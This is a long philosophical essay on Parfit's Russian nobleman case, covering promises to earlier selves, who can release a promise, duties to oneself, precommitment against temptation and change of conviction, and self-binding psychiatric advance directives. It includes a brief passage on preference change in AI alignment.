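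The account also depends on what the young man expects when he commits himself. If he had expected his ideals to return and they never did, his commitment would still have been genuine, even though his prediction was wrong. So the fact that he never endorses the commitment again doesn't by itself cancel it, and it leaves open what his wife owes him.

### How much unity there is

A defender of Parfit can accept most of Korsgaard's argument and still deny that the husband is fully one agent. Long projects unite only the parts of a life they involve. The Russian's marriage lasts through the whole story, but his politics don't, and Korsgaard agrees that having the same body throughout isn't enough to make him one agent. So the man might have a good deal of unity as a husband and very little as a reformer. Unity of agency would then come in degrees, much as connectedness does.

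She can answer that, for practical purposes, we have to treat the identity of states as more definite than that of nations, and that the same goes for people, because somebody has to own the estates and pay the debts. But her own theory also needs unity to come in degrees. If rational principles are what make something an action, irrational action looks impossible. As Garnett explains, she replies that a badly built house is still a house until it is too bad to count as one, and that a badly unified agent is likewise still an agent. So when she describes the young man as at war with himself, she is describing someone less unified than most people, and a Parfitian can say that the wife has noticed the same thing.

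Korsgaard's best defence is that unity is a task, and that failing at a task doesn't excuse you from it. Garnett isn't convinced that she has shown this. Unity might be a good quality in an agent, as imagination is, without being something that every agent must aim at to act at all.

The husband has to think of himself as one agent in order to act, but his wife is in a different position. She has watched him for decades, and when she asks whom she made her promise to, she is asking partly about what she has seen. Green (1999), in the course notes *Korsgaard's Kantian view of personal identity*, suggests that the practical standpoint itself relies on ordinary facts, since nobody can be the same agent in three months if they will have no perspective on the world by then. He adds that we are forced to be theoretical beings as much as practical ones. Korsgaard could reply that dealing with the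 man as a husband means taking his word as his own, and for most purposes it does. But Parfit asked the wife only to consider whether she also owes something to the young man, not to stop treating her husband as a person.

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, instead suggests in the sixth of Oxford's *John Locke Lectures* (2025) that the moral subject is a person who occupies a particular point of view. He proposes this to explain why people can wrong themselves, yet morality asks less of them in how they treat themselves than in how they treat others. If a lasting change of values counts as a new point of view, the socialist and the conservative are two subjects, however many links connect them. That would support the wife's sense that she owes something to a man other than the one in front of her. It would also mean that the young man's scheme binds someone else, which is harder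 to justify than binding himself.

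## Who can release a promise

If the wife treats her husband as one continuing person, he can release her under the ordinary rule. Ronquist, in *Conventionalism and the Wrong of Promise Breaking*, counts this rule as part of what people take promising to be. On the common view that Parfit describes, no wording can protect a promise from release, even wording about release.

### Promising to ignore a release

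The young Russian might try to get round this by also asking his wife to promise to ignore any later attempt to release her. But she would owe this second promise to him as well, so at fifty he can release her from it and then from the promise to refuse him. Adding further promises, each to ignore any release from the one before, fails for the same reason, and he can release her from all of them at once. A promise to ignore every release, "including any release from this promise", fails too, because on the common view a promise's content doesn't affect whether he can release her from it.

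The power of release belongs to the husband, and nothing his wife promises can take it from him. He would have to give it up himself. *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, by Daniel Muñoz, mentions two possibilities from a 1960 article by Daniel Kading. The receiver of a promise might promise in return never to release the promiser, or he might transfer the right of release to someone else. Kading thought the receiver loses the power in both cases.

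The return promise probably doesn't achieve this. If you promise your brother never to sell your car and then sell it, you have wronged your brother, but the buyer owns the car. Likewise, a husband who had promised never to release his wife would break his word by releasing her, but the release could still take effect. He would also owe that promise to his wife, so she could release him from it. If both of them wanted the money by then, they could release each other. Giving the power of release to somebody else seems more likely to work, because the husband could then no longer use it himself.

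### Singer's paradox

On the common view, then, the wife's promise lasts only as long as her husband wants it to. After that she may still use her veto, but she is no longer obliged to. For her husband, the arrangement is much like a promise to himself, made through his wife.

The American philosopher Marcus Singer argued in *On Duties to Oneself* (1959) that nobody can have a duty to themselves at all. His argument has three premises:

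1. Whenever A has a duty to B, B has a right against A.
2. Anyone who has a right against A can give it up, and A is then free of the duty.
3. Nobody can free themselves from their own obligation.

Suppose A and B are the same man. If he has a duty to himself, he has a right against himself, so he can give up the right and free himself from the duty. But by the third premise no one can free himself from a duty, so he never had one. *Paradoxical Obligations* (De Leeuw, 2025) gives the example of someone who promises themselves on New Year's Day to give up junk food, then tires of the resolution in July and drops it. On Singer's view they broke no promise, because "I promised myself" only expresses determination.

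Thomas Hobbes expressed this idea before Singer, writing in 1651 that a sovereign isn't subject to his own laws because he can repeal any that trouble him, and "he is free, that can be free when he will".

Singer's conclusion implies that if the Russian had promised only himself that he would give away the land, he would owe himself nothing at fifty, after his values had changed. The peasants' poverty might still give him a reason to give it away.

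Parfit's idea of earlier selves seems to answer Singer's argument, but it may also let the young man deny that he is bound. *New Year's Resolutions and The Problem of Self-Promising*, from the Prindle Institute, explains that on this idea, someone who breaks a resolution would be breaking a promise to a past version of themselves, and Singer's argument doesn't apply when there are two parties. But the young man both made and received this promise. If he has changed so much that the receiver is gone, the maker is gone too, and Parfit thinks a maker's later self can plausibly deny being bound.

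### Bound until released

Muñoz accepts Singer's first two premises for some duties to oneself and rejects the third. He borrows the philosopher G. A. Cohen's reply to Hobbes, that a sovereign's laws bind even the sovereign until he repeals them. Likewise, someone who can release himself from a duty still has it until he does so. If you enrol in a course, you have to turn up until you sign the form to drop it, even though you can sign it whenever you like.

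Muñoz also tests Hobbes's line in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. There it becomes ◊◊p → ◊p, where ◊ means "it is permissible that". This means that if you may make something permissible, it is already permissible, which is false. You may ask your neighbour Carol to lend you her bike, and if she agrees, you may ride it. It doesn't follow that you may ride it without asking. So a duty that you are free to cancel is not a contradiction.

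Muñoz accepts a drawback of this reply, that a duty to yourself never gives you a reason to comply with it. If you decide to do what the duty forbids, your decision counts as consent, and the duty disappears. The duty therefore has force only if you don't do what it forbids, and Muñoz thinks a reason not to do something can't depend on that.

Suppose again that the Russian had promised himself to give away the land. On Muñoz's account, he had a real duty while he was a socialist, but deciding to keep the land released him from it, so he couldn't have deliberately broken the promise. Muñoz suggests that some duties, such as the duty not to kill, may be too important to waive for trivial reasons, but a plan to give away an inheritance is hardly that important.

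Janis Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, objects that a duty must be something people can blame you for violating. In his example, a painter named Francis destroys his own masterpiece because his brother has ridiculed it, and afterwards blames himself. If destroying the painting also cancelled his duty not to destroy it, his self-blame would make no sense.

Suppose you have promised a friend a lift from the airport, and you know she would happily let you off. Muñoz thinks the promise then gives you no reason to drive there. Schaab replies that the promise lapses only if you ask her, so you can't just stay at home. Likewise, the Russian's wife may know that her husband would release her, but she has to refuse him until he does. His request to revoke the document can't count as a release, because she promised to refuse exactly that request. This would explain why Parfit has him add that he now releases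 her.

Connie Rosati argues in *The Importance of Self-Promises* (2011) that the real difficulty is telling apart releasing yourself from a promise and simply breaking it. Yuliya Kanygina answers in *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence* (2021) that a release counts only if it is autonomous, which requires that it fit the person's deeper desires and commitments. Schaab describes her example of a medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado, and a leading scientist who does the same after careful thought. On this account, only the scientist has released herself from the duty not to harm herself.

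This test works well for lapses, but it doesn't help the young Russian. If he gambled the estates away while still calling himself a socialist, he would be breaking his promise. If he thinks it over at fifty and no longer believes in the plan, he passes Kanygina's test and the release is valid. Rosati thinks that promises to oneself matter because they help people have authority over their own lives, but the older man can appeal to that same authority when he takes his promise back.

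### Duties that you can't waive yet

Paul Schofield rejects this approach. He thinks someone with a duty they could waive would be like a prisoner holding the key to his own handcuffs. He still believes in duties to oneself, because we can't always waive them at the time. On his account, a duty can come from your later perspective, with the interests and aims you will have then. If you smoke at twenty and have lung cancer at sixty, your sixty-year-old self could fairly demand that you stop at twenty. You can't release yourself from that demand at twenty, because you don't yet have the perspective it comes from.

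The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* applies this to the Russian, and the result favours the older man. The young man owes it to himself not to restrict his own later choices, and he can't waive this duty because he isn't fifty yet. So he was wrong to set up the arrangement. Schaab takes Schofield's account to cover duties to past selves too. In that case the older man might owe something to the young one, which only the young man could waive. He would have had to do so before the duty existed, and Schaab doubts that this would count as a waiver. So the account gives each man a complaint against the other and leaves open whose is stronger.

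Schofield's view also seems too strict. Muñoz points out that, on this view, he couldn't agree to have his wisdom teeth out, because he can't consent now for his later self, who will be sore tomorrow. Schofield replies that he leaves open how demanding these duties are. But they would have to be quite undemanding, because people restrict their own later choices all the time, and having a child restricts them far more than giving away a field does.

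Schaab's own proposal keeps the idea of perspectives but puts them all in the present. He thinks you can owe something to yourself in a particular role and can release yourself only from within that role. A philosopher who owes it to himself *as a philosopher* to finish a paper can't get out of it just because he would like to play video games. Likewise, the Russian would be held to his plan if he were still a socialist and merely wanted a new carriage. If he is no longer a socialist, he can't release himself in that role, but it is less clear whether the promise still binds him. Schaab also says that a duty binds you only if you can appreciate the reasons behind it, and that its hold weakens when two perspectives are too far apart, so the promise may fade along with his ideals.

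Molina (2023), in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, questions Singer's third premise even where two people are involved, arguing that you can have an obligation to someone else while keeping the power to release yourself. The young man could have taken on an obligation like this to the peasants, but it would not have helped him, because the power would have passed to the older man.

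Allen Habib, in *Promises to the Self* (2009), also thinks that people can make promises to themselves. He notes that an army paymaster owes herself her own wages just as literally as she owes another soldier his. He adds that most churches have duties that bind only the clergy, and that most let their clergy leave. A priest has to keep the rules for priests, although he could stop being one. On this model, the older Russian has given up his old promise without breaking it. Habib's main example is a pledge of sobriety, and he says a religious vow would serve as well. Both are good comparisons for the wife's promise.

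### Four answers to who may release the wife

A woman who has stopped drinking gives her brother the key to her wine cellar and makes him promise never to give it back. One bad night she begs him for it. Ten years later she asks again, calmly, because abstinence no longer matters to her as much.

A monk takes vows for life at twenty-two and asks his abbot to promise never to let him leave. At forty he still believes in God but no longer sees the point of living as a monk, and he asks to leave.

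The wife, the brother and the abbot have each promised to refuse a later request. The table shows what happens to each under four views of who can release them.

| Who can release the promise | The wife | The brother | The abbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier self only | Must refuse for good | Must refuse for good if she has changed enough | Must keep the monk for life |
| The person now | Free to consent | Free to return the key after ten years, and on the bad night too unless her judgement is clouded | Free to let him go |
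| Both together | Must refuse, since the young man allowed no exceptions | Free to return the key on any terms she set in advance | Must keep the monk for life |
| A third party named in advance | Depends on the third party | Depends on the third party | Depends on the third party |

**Only the earlier self can release the promise.** This follows from Parfit's argument that the Russian's wife owes her promise to the young man her husband used to be. Oddly, it lets the drinker release her brother while she still believes in abstinence and has little reason to. If she changes her mind deeply enough, she becomes a later self and loses the power just when she has a use for it. A defender can reply that a new attitude to wine is too small a change to make a new self, so she can have the key. But the monk, like the Russian, has lost what his whole life was organised around, and this answer would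 keep him in the monastery until he dies because of what he wanted at twenty-two, which is unacceptable. If the rule is wrong for the monk, its defender has to explain why it is right for the Russian, and can't do so by pointing to how much either man has changed.

One answer is that the person as they are now can release the promise. The monk can then leave, and the drinker can have her key back after ten years. Taken literally, this answer would also let her brother hand it over on the bad night, so it needs Parfit's condition that the person's judgement is clear, or Kanygina's that the release is autonomous. Even then, it may release people too easily. A sane monk can want to leave during one miserable winter, and he may have taken vows partly to get through such winters. A waiting period would mostly prevent this. The problem is more serious for the Russian, because under this answer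 nobody can make him a promise that outlasts his convictions.

If both selves must release the promise together, the older man has to ask and the young man has to agree. Schaab mentions that two people can end a duty by deciding something together, but these two can never meet. The wife might ask what the young man *would* have agreed to. Schofield gives a good reason to distrust that, since knowing that someone would let you into their house if you asked doesn't entitle you to walk in. So the young man's agreement has to come from terms he actually set. This suits the drinker, who could have told her brother to return the key if she asked for it in daylight, three months in a row. She and her later self both want to avoid a relapse, so they can agree on terms. The young monk, however, would have refused any term that let him leave for losing his vocation, because that was what he was guarding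 against. For him, requiring both selves to agree gives the same unacceptable result as leaving the decision to the earlier self.

Kading also suggests naming a third party in advance who can release the promise. The young Russian could give this power to an old friend from his socialist days. He would have to give it up for good, because if he could take it back whenever he liked, nothing would have changed. The choice of friend then matters a great deal, since the friend might turn conservative himself, or stay a zealot and refuse out of spite. Where only the estates are at stake, the older man may have to put up with this. The drinker shouldn't have to ask a doctor's permission for a glass of wine for the rest of her life, so in her case the power needs a time limit. Similarly, the Catholic Church requires a monk in perpetual vows to ask its authorities for a dispensation. That seems acceptable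 as long as they let sincere applicants go. If they could refuse indefinitely, the monk would be no better off than if his younger self had the only say.

When a promise is about how a person will live, that person's present self has the best claim to release it, judging clearly and after some delay. None of the other three answers reliably lets the monk leave. The Russian's case is different because much of what his wife's promise protects concerns other people's lives. If the peasants' interest is the reason to hold her to it, the young man asked her to make the promise to the wrong person. She could have promised the peasants that she would never consent. They could release her, but they would have little reason to, and her husband couldn't, however much he had changed. Parfit's argument wouldn't weaken this promise either, as long as she and the peasants stayed much the same.

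The monk's own vow, unlike the abbot's promise, already works this way because he made it to God. His change of heart doesn't release him, so he has to ask for release from people who claim to speak for God. The older Russian would have no promise to cancel, though he could still complain that the young man had no business signing away the estates. The law handles such transfers separately, through devices such as trusts and completed gifts.

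## Binding oneself against temptation and against a change of conviction

The drinker who gave her brother the key to her cellar and the Russian who got a promise from his wife both expected to want something later that they didn't want at the time, and both asked someone else to stop them from acting on it. This is *precommitment*, a commitment that people make because they expect their later choices to differ from what they want now. Hardly anyone thinks the brother should hand over the key when she wants a drink. The wife's choice is harder, and most of the theory of precommitment developed around cases like the brother's.

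In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) says he likes to ask his graduate students how the shipmates in the most famous example know which Ulysses to trust. (Ulysses is the Roman name for Odysseus.) The crew have a decent answer, because they know what the Sirens' song does to people, they know it will stop once the ship has passed, and they can expect him to thank them by evening. The Russian's wife can't say any of this, because her husband isn't under a spell, nobody expects his socialism to come back, and he isn't going to thank her.

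### Why people bind themselves

Economists came to the subject through saving and spending. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagines someone planning how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over a period of years. The planner gives each future pleasure a weight that depends on how far off it is. Strotz finds that such a person, if free to reconsider, would generally not stick to the plan, even if everything turned out as expected.

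Suppose you give a pleasure today its full weight, one a year away a weight of 0.6, and one two years away a weight of 0.5. You can have a treat worth 10 next year or a treat worth 15 the year after. Today the earlier treat counts for 6 and the later one for 7.5, so you plan to wait. A year later, the earlier treat is available immediately and counts for 10, while the later one is still a year away and counts for 9. You take the earlier treat, although you have learned nothing new and like both treats as much as before.

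The reversal happens because the weights fall unevenly, steeply in the first year and gently in the second. If they fell by the same fraction each year, to 0.6 and then 0.36, you would prefer the earlier treat both times (6 against 5.4, then 10 against 9). Strotz showed that in his model a steady rate is the only one under which people always confirm their earlier plans. That means the weight on a pleasure *t* years away must be *k* to the power *t*, for some fixed number *k*.

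Strotz describes two ways to respond to knowing that you reverse your plans. One is *consistent planning*, which means giving up the ideal plan for the best one you will actually follow. The other is precommitment, or binding yourself in advance. Strotz did this by having his nine-month salary paid over twelve months, though he could have used the interest he lost. He adds that people who join the army to settle themselves down should expect to regret it at times, "for otherwise precommitment would have had no purpose". He was puzzled that people don't bind themselves more often, and explained that they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, so they will give something up to keep their options open.

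Strotz's planner drops yesterday's plan without any unexpected change in tastes. Economists still mostly think of this sort of case. According to Shefrin (2025), when they speak of changing utility functions, they typically mean that people appear to change their minds, for instance by repeatedly putting off a job until tomorrow.

*Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), by the economist Thomas Schelling, contrasts two hotel guests who both know that they will want to watch the late film. One treats the later wish as something to satisfy and makes sure the room has a television. The other treats it as something to defeat and asks for a room without one, and might even pay extra for it. Schelling then turns to the people who have to help and asks the wife's question in general terms. If we promise someone that we will frustrate him later, and he then releases us from the promise,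 must we keep it, and if not, may we?

Schelling thinks bystanders usually find it easy to decide which of a person's conflicting wishes to respect. They discount a person's refusal to get out of bed because he isn't fully awake, and they stop a drunk from giving all his money away. Schelling sorts the usual cases by what has gone wrong: drowsiness, overexcitement, passion, absorption in a film or a puzzle, terror, appetite, and plain failure to persevere.

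The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster gave the subject its fullest treatment. In *Ulysses Revisited*, the opening part of his book, Elster (2000) lists passion, preference change and time-inconsistency (Strotz's problem) as separate reasons for self-binding. People protect themselves by removing an option, by attaching a penalty or delay to it, or by keeping themselves from knowing that it exists. A smoker who announces that she has quit is using the second method, because a relapse would now embarrass her.

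Elster also changed his mind about political self-binding. His 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens* treated constitutions and central banks as ways a people binds itself against its own impulses. Many writers have made this comparison, and the second part of *Ulysses Unbound* traces it to Spinoza, who pointed out that Persian kings could not repeal certain laws. But Elster partly withdraws the comparison there, because the people who write a constitution often mean to bind others, such as future majorities.

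This correction matters for the young Russian, whom Elster discusses in the same book, in his section on variations of Parfit's story. The Russian speaks as if he were Ulysses. But if Parfit is right about later selves, the Russian is closer to the politician who entrenches a law to keep the next generation of voters from repealing it.

### Five minutes online

To show what precommitment can achieve, Richard Pettigrew (2021) imagines in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that he has been working all morning and would like to look at social media for five minutes. But he knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty, and that he will regret it as soon as he logs off.

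Pettigrew only ranks the outcomes, but invented numbers make the reasoning easier to follow. At one o'clock, let five minutes online be worth 10 to him, no time online 6, and thirty minutes 2. He can't get the 10 by planning to log on and leave after five minutes, because at five past one he will rank thirty minutes highest and stay. Logging on therefore leads to the outcome worth 2. If he takes this into account, he stays off and gets 6, avoiding the worst outcome but missing the best. Decision theorists call this *sophisticated choice*, and it is Strotz's consistent planning on a small scale.

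Now suppose that at 12:59 he can install an app that logs him off after five minutes, and that installing it reduces the value of the outcome by 1. If he installs it and logs on, he gets five minutes online, worth 10 − 1 = 9. Without it, the best he can manage is 6, so he should install it. The same would be true for any reduction below 4. He would get the full 10 only if he could log off after five minutes without the app.

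He assigns the same numbers at 1:31, after logging off, as he did at 12:59, with five minutes ranked first and thirty last. He therefore approves of the app both before and after it stops him, and objects only while he is looking at the screen. That makes it easy to justify letting the app stop him, and it would be just as easy to justify a colleague taking his phone away at his request.

Pettigrew points out a drawback even here. Many philosophers think that removing someone's options reduces their autonomy, especially if they would have chosen one of those options. By that standard, the app reduces the autonomy of the man at five past one. One can answer that the whole person is still in charge, since he is following a course that he will largely endorse. But this answer works only in cases where the person will endorse the course.

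### What the nobleman's case lacks

The same reasoning applies to the Russian. At twenty-five he values the gift at 10 and keeping the land at 2. At fifty he would swap the figures, and on the usual reading of the story he still would at eighty. The document is clearly worthwhile by the young man's figures. The app is clearly worthwhile too, but the man at 1:31 agrees with using it, whereas none of the Russian's later selves agrees with the young man. His wife therefore can't defend her refusal by saying "You'll see it my way tomorrow."

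You can also tell the two kinds of case apart by asking the later person about a distant date. Strotz's spender would happily agree to start saving in two years' time, as he always does. A smoker who wants a cigarette now may still want to have given up by next summer. But if you asked the Russian at fifty whether he would like to give away the land at seventy, he would say no, because he no longer wants to give it away at all.

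Parfit's cigarette promise illustrates the same difference between temptation and a change of conviction. Parfit thinks you may refuse a friend whose addiction has clouded her judgement, and that you don't need a theory of successive selves to explain why. You are committed to her, the same woman who is now pleading with you. He would say the same if she were in great pain or under extreme stress. She probably still wants to be a non-smoker, so refusing also helps her get something she wants.

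None of Schelling's kinds of impairment fits the older man, who is awake and sober and has had years to think, but passion might fit the younger one. Schelling includes patriotism and religious fervour under passion, as moods that give certain values "absolute domination", and lists tearing up one's will among their results. A conservative husband could say that this describes a young man signing away his inheritance. Schelling means moods that pass quickly, though, and the story gives no sign that the young man's socialism was one of those. Still, anyone who argues from impaired judgement has to examine both men.

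Schelling also reports a suggestion of Elster's for finding the authentic self. Typically only one of the two selves makes plans, and Elster proposed this as a reason to side with that one. The smoker who wants to quit throws away her cigarettes and warns her friends, while the smoker with a craving thinks only about the next cigarette. The test works for the smoker and for the man with the app, but it doesn't favor the young Russian over his older self, because a man of fifty who owns estates also makes long-term plans and might even ask his wife to promise never to let him become a socialist again.

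The theory of *resolute choice* would support the young man without any of this. It holds that you should pick the plan that would best satisfy your present preferences if you followed it to the letter, and then follow it. Pettigrew objects that once you can make a plan for your whole life, this theory binds you to it from then on and makes it irrational to act on any new preference. He doubts that "the dead hand of the past" should grip us so tightly. A girl who planned at twelve to become a nun would have to become one. In the temptation case, the plan lasts half an hour and the person's original preferences return at the end, so being bound by it seems harmless. The Russian's plan would still bind him after his original preferences were gone for good.

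### Three ways to stop being a socialist

Even if the older man's judgement is sound and he won't change back, there may be something wrong with how he came to want the land. Parfit says only that the man's ideals fade, which could happen in at least three ways.

In one version, he inherits, gets used to good dinners and a large house, and one day notices that he hasn't thought about the peasants for years.

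In another case, he learns that the gift would harm the peasants, perhaps because they would take on the estates' heavy debts along with the land. Strictly speaking, only his beliefs have changed.

In the last case, his relatives manipulate him because they stand to lose if he gives the land away. They hide letters from his old comrades, invent stories about the villages, and are warm to him only when he talks like a landowner. After ten years of this, he sincerely believes in property rights.

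The table sets these against six tests that people might use to decide whether a change weakens the later person's authority.

| Test | He grows comfortable | He learns of the harm | His relatives work on him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is his judgement impaired? | No | No | No |
| Will he change back? | Unlikely | Only on new evidence | Perhaps, if he gets away from them |
| Does he rely on a false belief? | Not necessarily | Not if the evidence is sound | Yes |
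| Did others manipulate him? | No | No | Yes |
| Would the young man have accepted the process? | No | Yes | No |
| Does he endorse his values on reflection? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Impaired judgement explains the cigarette promise, but it doesn't distinguish between these three men, because someone who has been lied to can still reason well from the lies.

Whether the person will change back is a useful guide when a state comes and goes, as some episodes of mental illness do, but a poor one otherwise. If relatives change a person's opinions so thoroughly that he never changes back, that permanence doesn't make the new opinions any more his own. Sometimes there is also no time to find out, as when a lifelong atheist asks for a priest on his deathbed.

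If the husband changed his mind because of a belief that may be false, his wife can check it. If he says that the debts would ruin the peasants, she can look at the accounts. If he is right, she has a good reason to consent whether she thinks she is bound to the young man or the older one, since the young man wanted to help the peasants and not merely to be rid of the land. If he is wrong, she can show him the figures, and he should withdraw the request. Beliefs also complicate the comfortable man's case, because people who are doing well out of an arrangement tend to pick up beliefs that justify it. He may tell her that the peasants would only drink the money, and she would do well to ask when he started to think so.

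### Manipulation and later approval

Manipulation is the clearest reason to discount the later man's values. The relatives may argue with him as much as they like, but they may not change his mind by means that would stop working if he knew about them. One might therefore tell him everything and see whether he still approves. Pettigrew describes a similar test, which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed for "nudges", the small changes in presentation that governments use to steer people's choices. A nudge passes if the people it influenced are happy with both the influence and the result once they know how it worked.

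In Pettigrew's counterexample, which draws on work by L. A. Paul and Sunstein, a government that wants more people to adopt uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail on a man who is strongly opposed to having children. He gives in, adopts a child and comes to love it. When he finds out what the government did, he says he is glad, because raising this child is the most important thing in his life. The government passes the test, yet it plainly violated his autonomy, and he now judges its influence by the love that this influence produced.

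Schelling makes a similar point about Captain Ahab. In an early film of *Moby Dick*, three sailors hold Ahab down while the blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to close the wound. Ahab begs them not to. Ahab shows no grievance afterwards, and Schelling at first took this to be an easy case, but he later began to doubt it. If you hurt somebody else so that I may live, my thanking you doesn't prove that you did right, and perhaps the Ahab who recovers is in no better position to speak for the Ahab who was burned. Schelling also notes that he writes about such things only when he is awake and in no pain, so his writing leaves out the view of the self that would rather stay in bed.

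If a person's later approval can't show that the means were acceptable, neither can their approval of their own preferences. The Russian at twenty-five wants to be a socialist, and at fifty he is content to have outgrown it. Pettigrew observes the same about parenthood, where people's preferences about their own preferences often change along with the rest. According to *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, using a person's preferences to break a tie between their preferences only raises the question of which preference to use. Because these higher-level preferences change too, every man in the table passes the last test.

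But the adoption case also shows that past manipulation doesn't determine what to do now. Nobody would take the child away. The father has a serious complaint against the government, but his present love should still guide his life. The important difference in the Russian's case is that his relatives want the land to stay in the family, so if his wife consents, they get what they lied for. She can reasonably refuse while they are still deceiving him. She should also tell him what they did and give him time away from them before she takes a new request seriously. If he has read the letters, spent a year elsewhere and still believes in property, it becomes much harder for her to say that his opinions aren't his own.

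### Comfort, and whose process counts

The comfortable man is the most ordinary of the three cases and the most difficult. Nobody lied to him, and he clearly fails only one test in the table, because the young man wouldn't have accepted the process.

Macintosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, offers a strict version of this test. He argues that people can have good reason to change what they want if the change would get them more of what they originally wanted. In his example, I have many marbles and you have none. You want as many of mine as possible, and I am tired of guarding them, so I offer you five if you come to want exactly five. Five is better than none by your present wishes, so you should change them. Macintosh thinks someone remains the same person through a change of preferences if the later ones evolved rationally from the earlier ones. After chemical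 brainwashing or some other trauma, he says, we might speak of a new person.

Growing comfortable falls somewhere between the two. It did nothing for the socialist's aims, but it wasn't a trauma either. Macintosh's standard is also too strict to use on the husband, because almost any real change of heart would fail it. In the reversed story, a young reactionary becomes a socialist at fifty. If he did so after years of talking to the people on his land, the change didn't serve his original wish to keep them off it, but it would be odd to say that he has less authority over his own promises as a result.

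A looser test works better, namely whether the younger man would have accepted the way he changed, regardless of where it led. A young socialist who takes ideas seriously should accept that argument, experience and new evidence may alter his opinions. He wouldn't accept good dinners as a reason to abandon the poor, just as a young reactionary wouldn't accept flattery from radicals as a reason to change his views. This test treats both stories alike. The comfortable man still fails it, but the man who was argued out of his socialism passes.

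But most people's values would fail this test too. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, bring together research suggesting that people form preferences largely through what they do, the tools they use and the company they keep. After making a choice, for example, people often come to value the option they chose more highly and the one they rejected less. If the dinners disqualify the older man, picking up socialism from friends would disqualify the younger one, and neither would have any authority.

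So the wife shouldn't treat her husband's growing comfortable as she would treat a craving or a fraud. She can put his old arguments to him, as she could on Korsgaard's view, and make him wait. If he has thought about it and still wants to be released, his new values are about as much his own as most people's are. She can still refuse for the peasants' sake, because whether he may take the land back from them is a separate question.

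Kanwal and Tran write about artificial intelligence, where the question has become practical. They argue that systems which recommend videos or act as companions help shape what their users want, so designers can't simply aim to satisfy existing preferences. Their conditions for an acceptable influence overlap with the tests above. People's values should be coherent, endorsed on reflection, "epistemically grounded" and protected from manipulation, and people should keep the power to act when they are uncertain. The Russian variants show that a person can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others, since the man whose relatives deceived him endorses his values as sincerely as anyone.

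Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that it is unclear what it means to align a system with a person whose preferences change. They suggest holding a general assistant to the standard of a good assistant instead. A system that had served the Russian for thirty years would face the same question as his wife, whether to hold him to his younger self's commitment, and would also have to consider whether it had, like the relatives, influenced his change of conviction.

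### How well people foresee their own change

Precommitment against a change of conviction depends on forecasting that change, and the young man is unusual in doing so. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. Young, middle-aged and older people all thought they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future. The researchers also found that people would overpay for a future chance to enjoy the things they like today.

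One side of the comparison rests on memory, so the same gap would appear if people forecast fairly well but exaggerated how different they used to be. This is hard to rule out for values in particular, because few people write down at twenty what they care about. The result is also an average, so it doesn't show that any particular person who expects to stay the same is mistaken.

If the finding is roughly right, people who think their values are final will rarely do what the Russian did, because they see no need to protect those values. They will also make lifelong pledges too easily, because they expect to go on liking the result. Such a pledge is weaker evidence of what someone wanted for their later self, since they never seriously imagined that self disagreeing.

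To his credit, the Russian did imagine that his ideals might fade. Strotz would also have trusted him more than most. He suggested letting people bind their future spending as long as the binding didn't begin for a couple of years, since people judge fairly between two distant dates when neither is close enough to tempt them. The Russian won't inherit for several years, so no immediate pleasure distorts his view. But Strotz made this suggestion only for a world without risk or uncertainty, and for someone who isn't ignorant of future facts. The Russian didn't know how his ideals might fade. His wife promised to refuse him if he ever changed his mind, so her promise applies whether he changes it because he found out about the debts or because he got used to the dinners.

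## Advance directives in mental illness and dementia

An advance directive is a document in which someone states, while able to decide, how doctors should treat them if they later lose that ability. Many people write one for a time when they won't be able to communicate, such as during a coma. The harder cases involve patients who are awake, can speak, and object. Like the Russian's wife, their doctors hold an instruction from a person who expected the objection. But doctors can't each settle the matter privately, so legislators and courts have had to write rules.

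Mental illness that comes and goes raises a different problem from dementia, because a patient usually returns to her earlier wishes after a manic episode but does not once she has advanced dementia.

### Consenting now to treatment one will refuse

*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) defines a *self-binding directive* as a psychiatric advance directive in which the patient consents beforehand to involuntary admission and treatment under conditions she specifies. Many writers call it a Ulysses contract.

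Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder has had three manic episodes. Each began with a week of sleeping three hours a night, and in each she spent her savings and threw out anyone who suggested a doctor. While she is well, she writes a self-binding directive with her psychiatrist and her sister. It lists the warning signs, the drugs that have helped, and how long a hospital may keep her. The next spring she stops sleeping, and her sister phones the clinic. The doctors conclude that she can't currently decide about admission, and they admit her, although she tells them she has never felt better. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) explains that patients cannot revoke such a directive during the kind of crisis they wrote it for.

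The main benefit of a self-binding directive is earlier treatment. Scholten and colleagues note that people showing early warning signs typically don't yet meet the legal criteria for involuntary admission. With a directive, a person can set her own criteria, so that treatment starts before she has run up debts or lost friends.

The timing is also the weakest part of the idea. Doctors normally override a refusal only if the patient lacks *mental capacity*, the ability to make treatment decisions based on her own fundamental values and preferences. If she still has capacity when her sister phones, the doctors would be forcing treatment on someone who can decide for herself, because of what she wanted last year. Acting earlier makes the directive more helpful to her but leaves the doctors less sure that she has lost capacity. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar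 disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the main concern that has held such directives back.

Some theorists have proposed letting doctors carry out the directive whether or not the patient has capacity. A patient with capacity would then be in the position of the Russian at fifty, whose wife must refuse him although his judgement is sound. Gergel and colleagues call this the most controversial of the proposed models.

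### Where the law allows it

The Netherlands has had legislation on self-binding directives since 2008 and revised it in 2020. Under the current Act, the patient must be at least sixteen, and an independent physician must confirm that she has capacity when she writes the directive. She has to describe the circumstances in which staff must treat her, the treatment, its maximum duration, and the conditions for stopping it.

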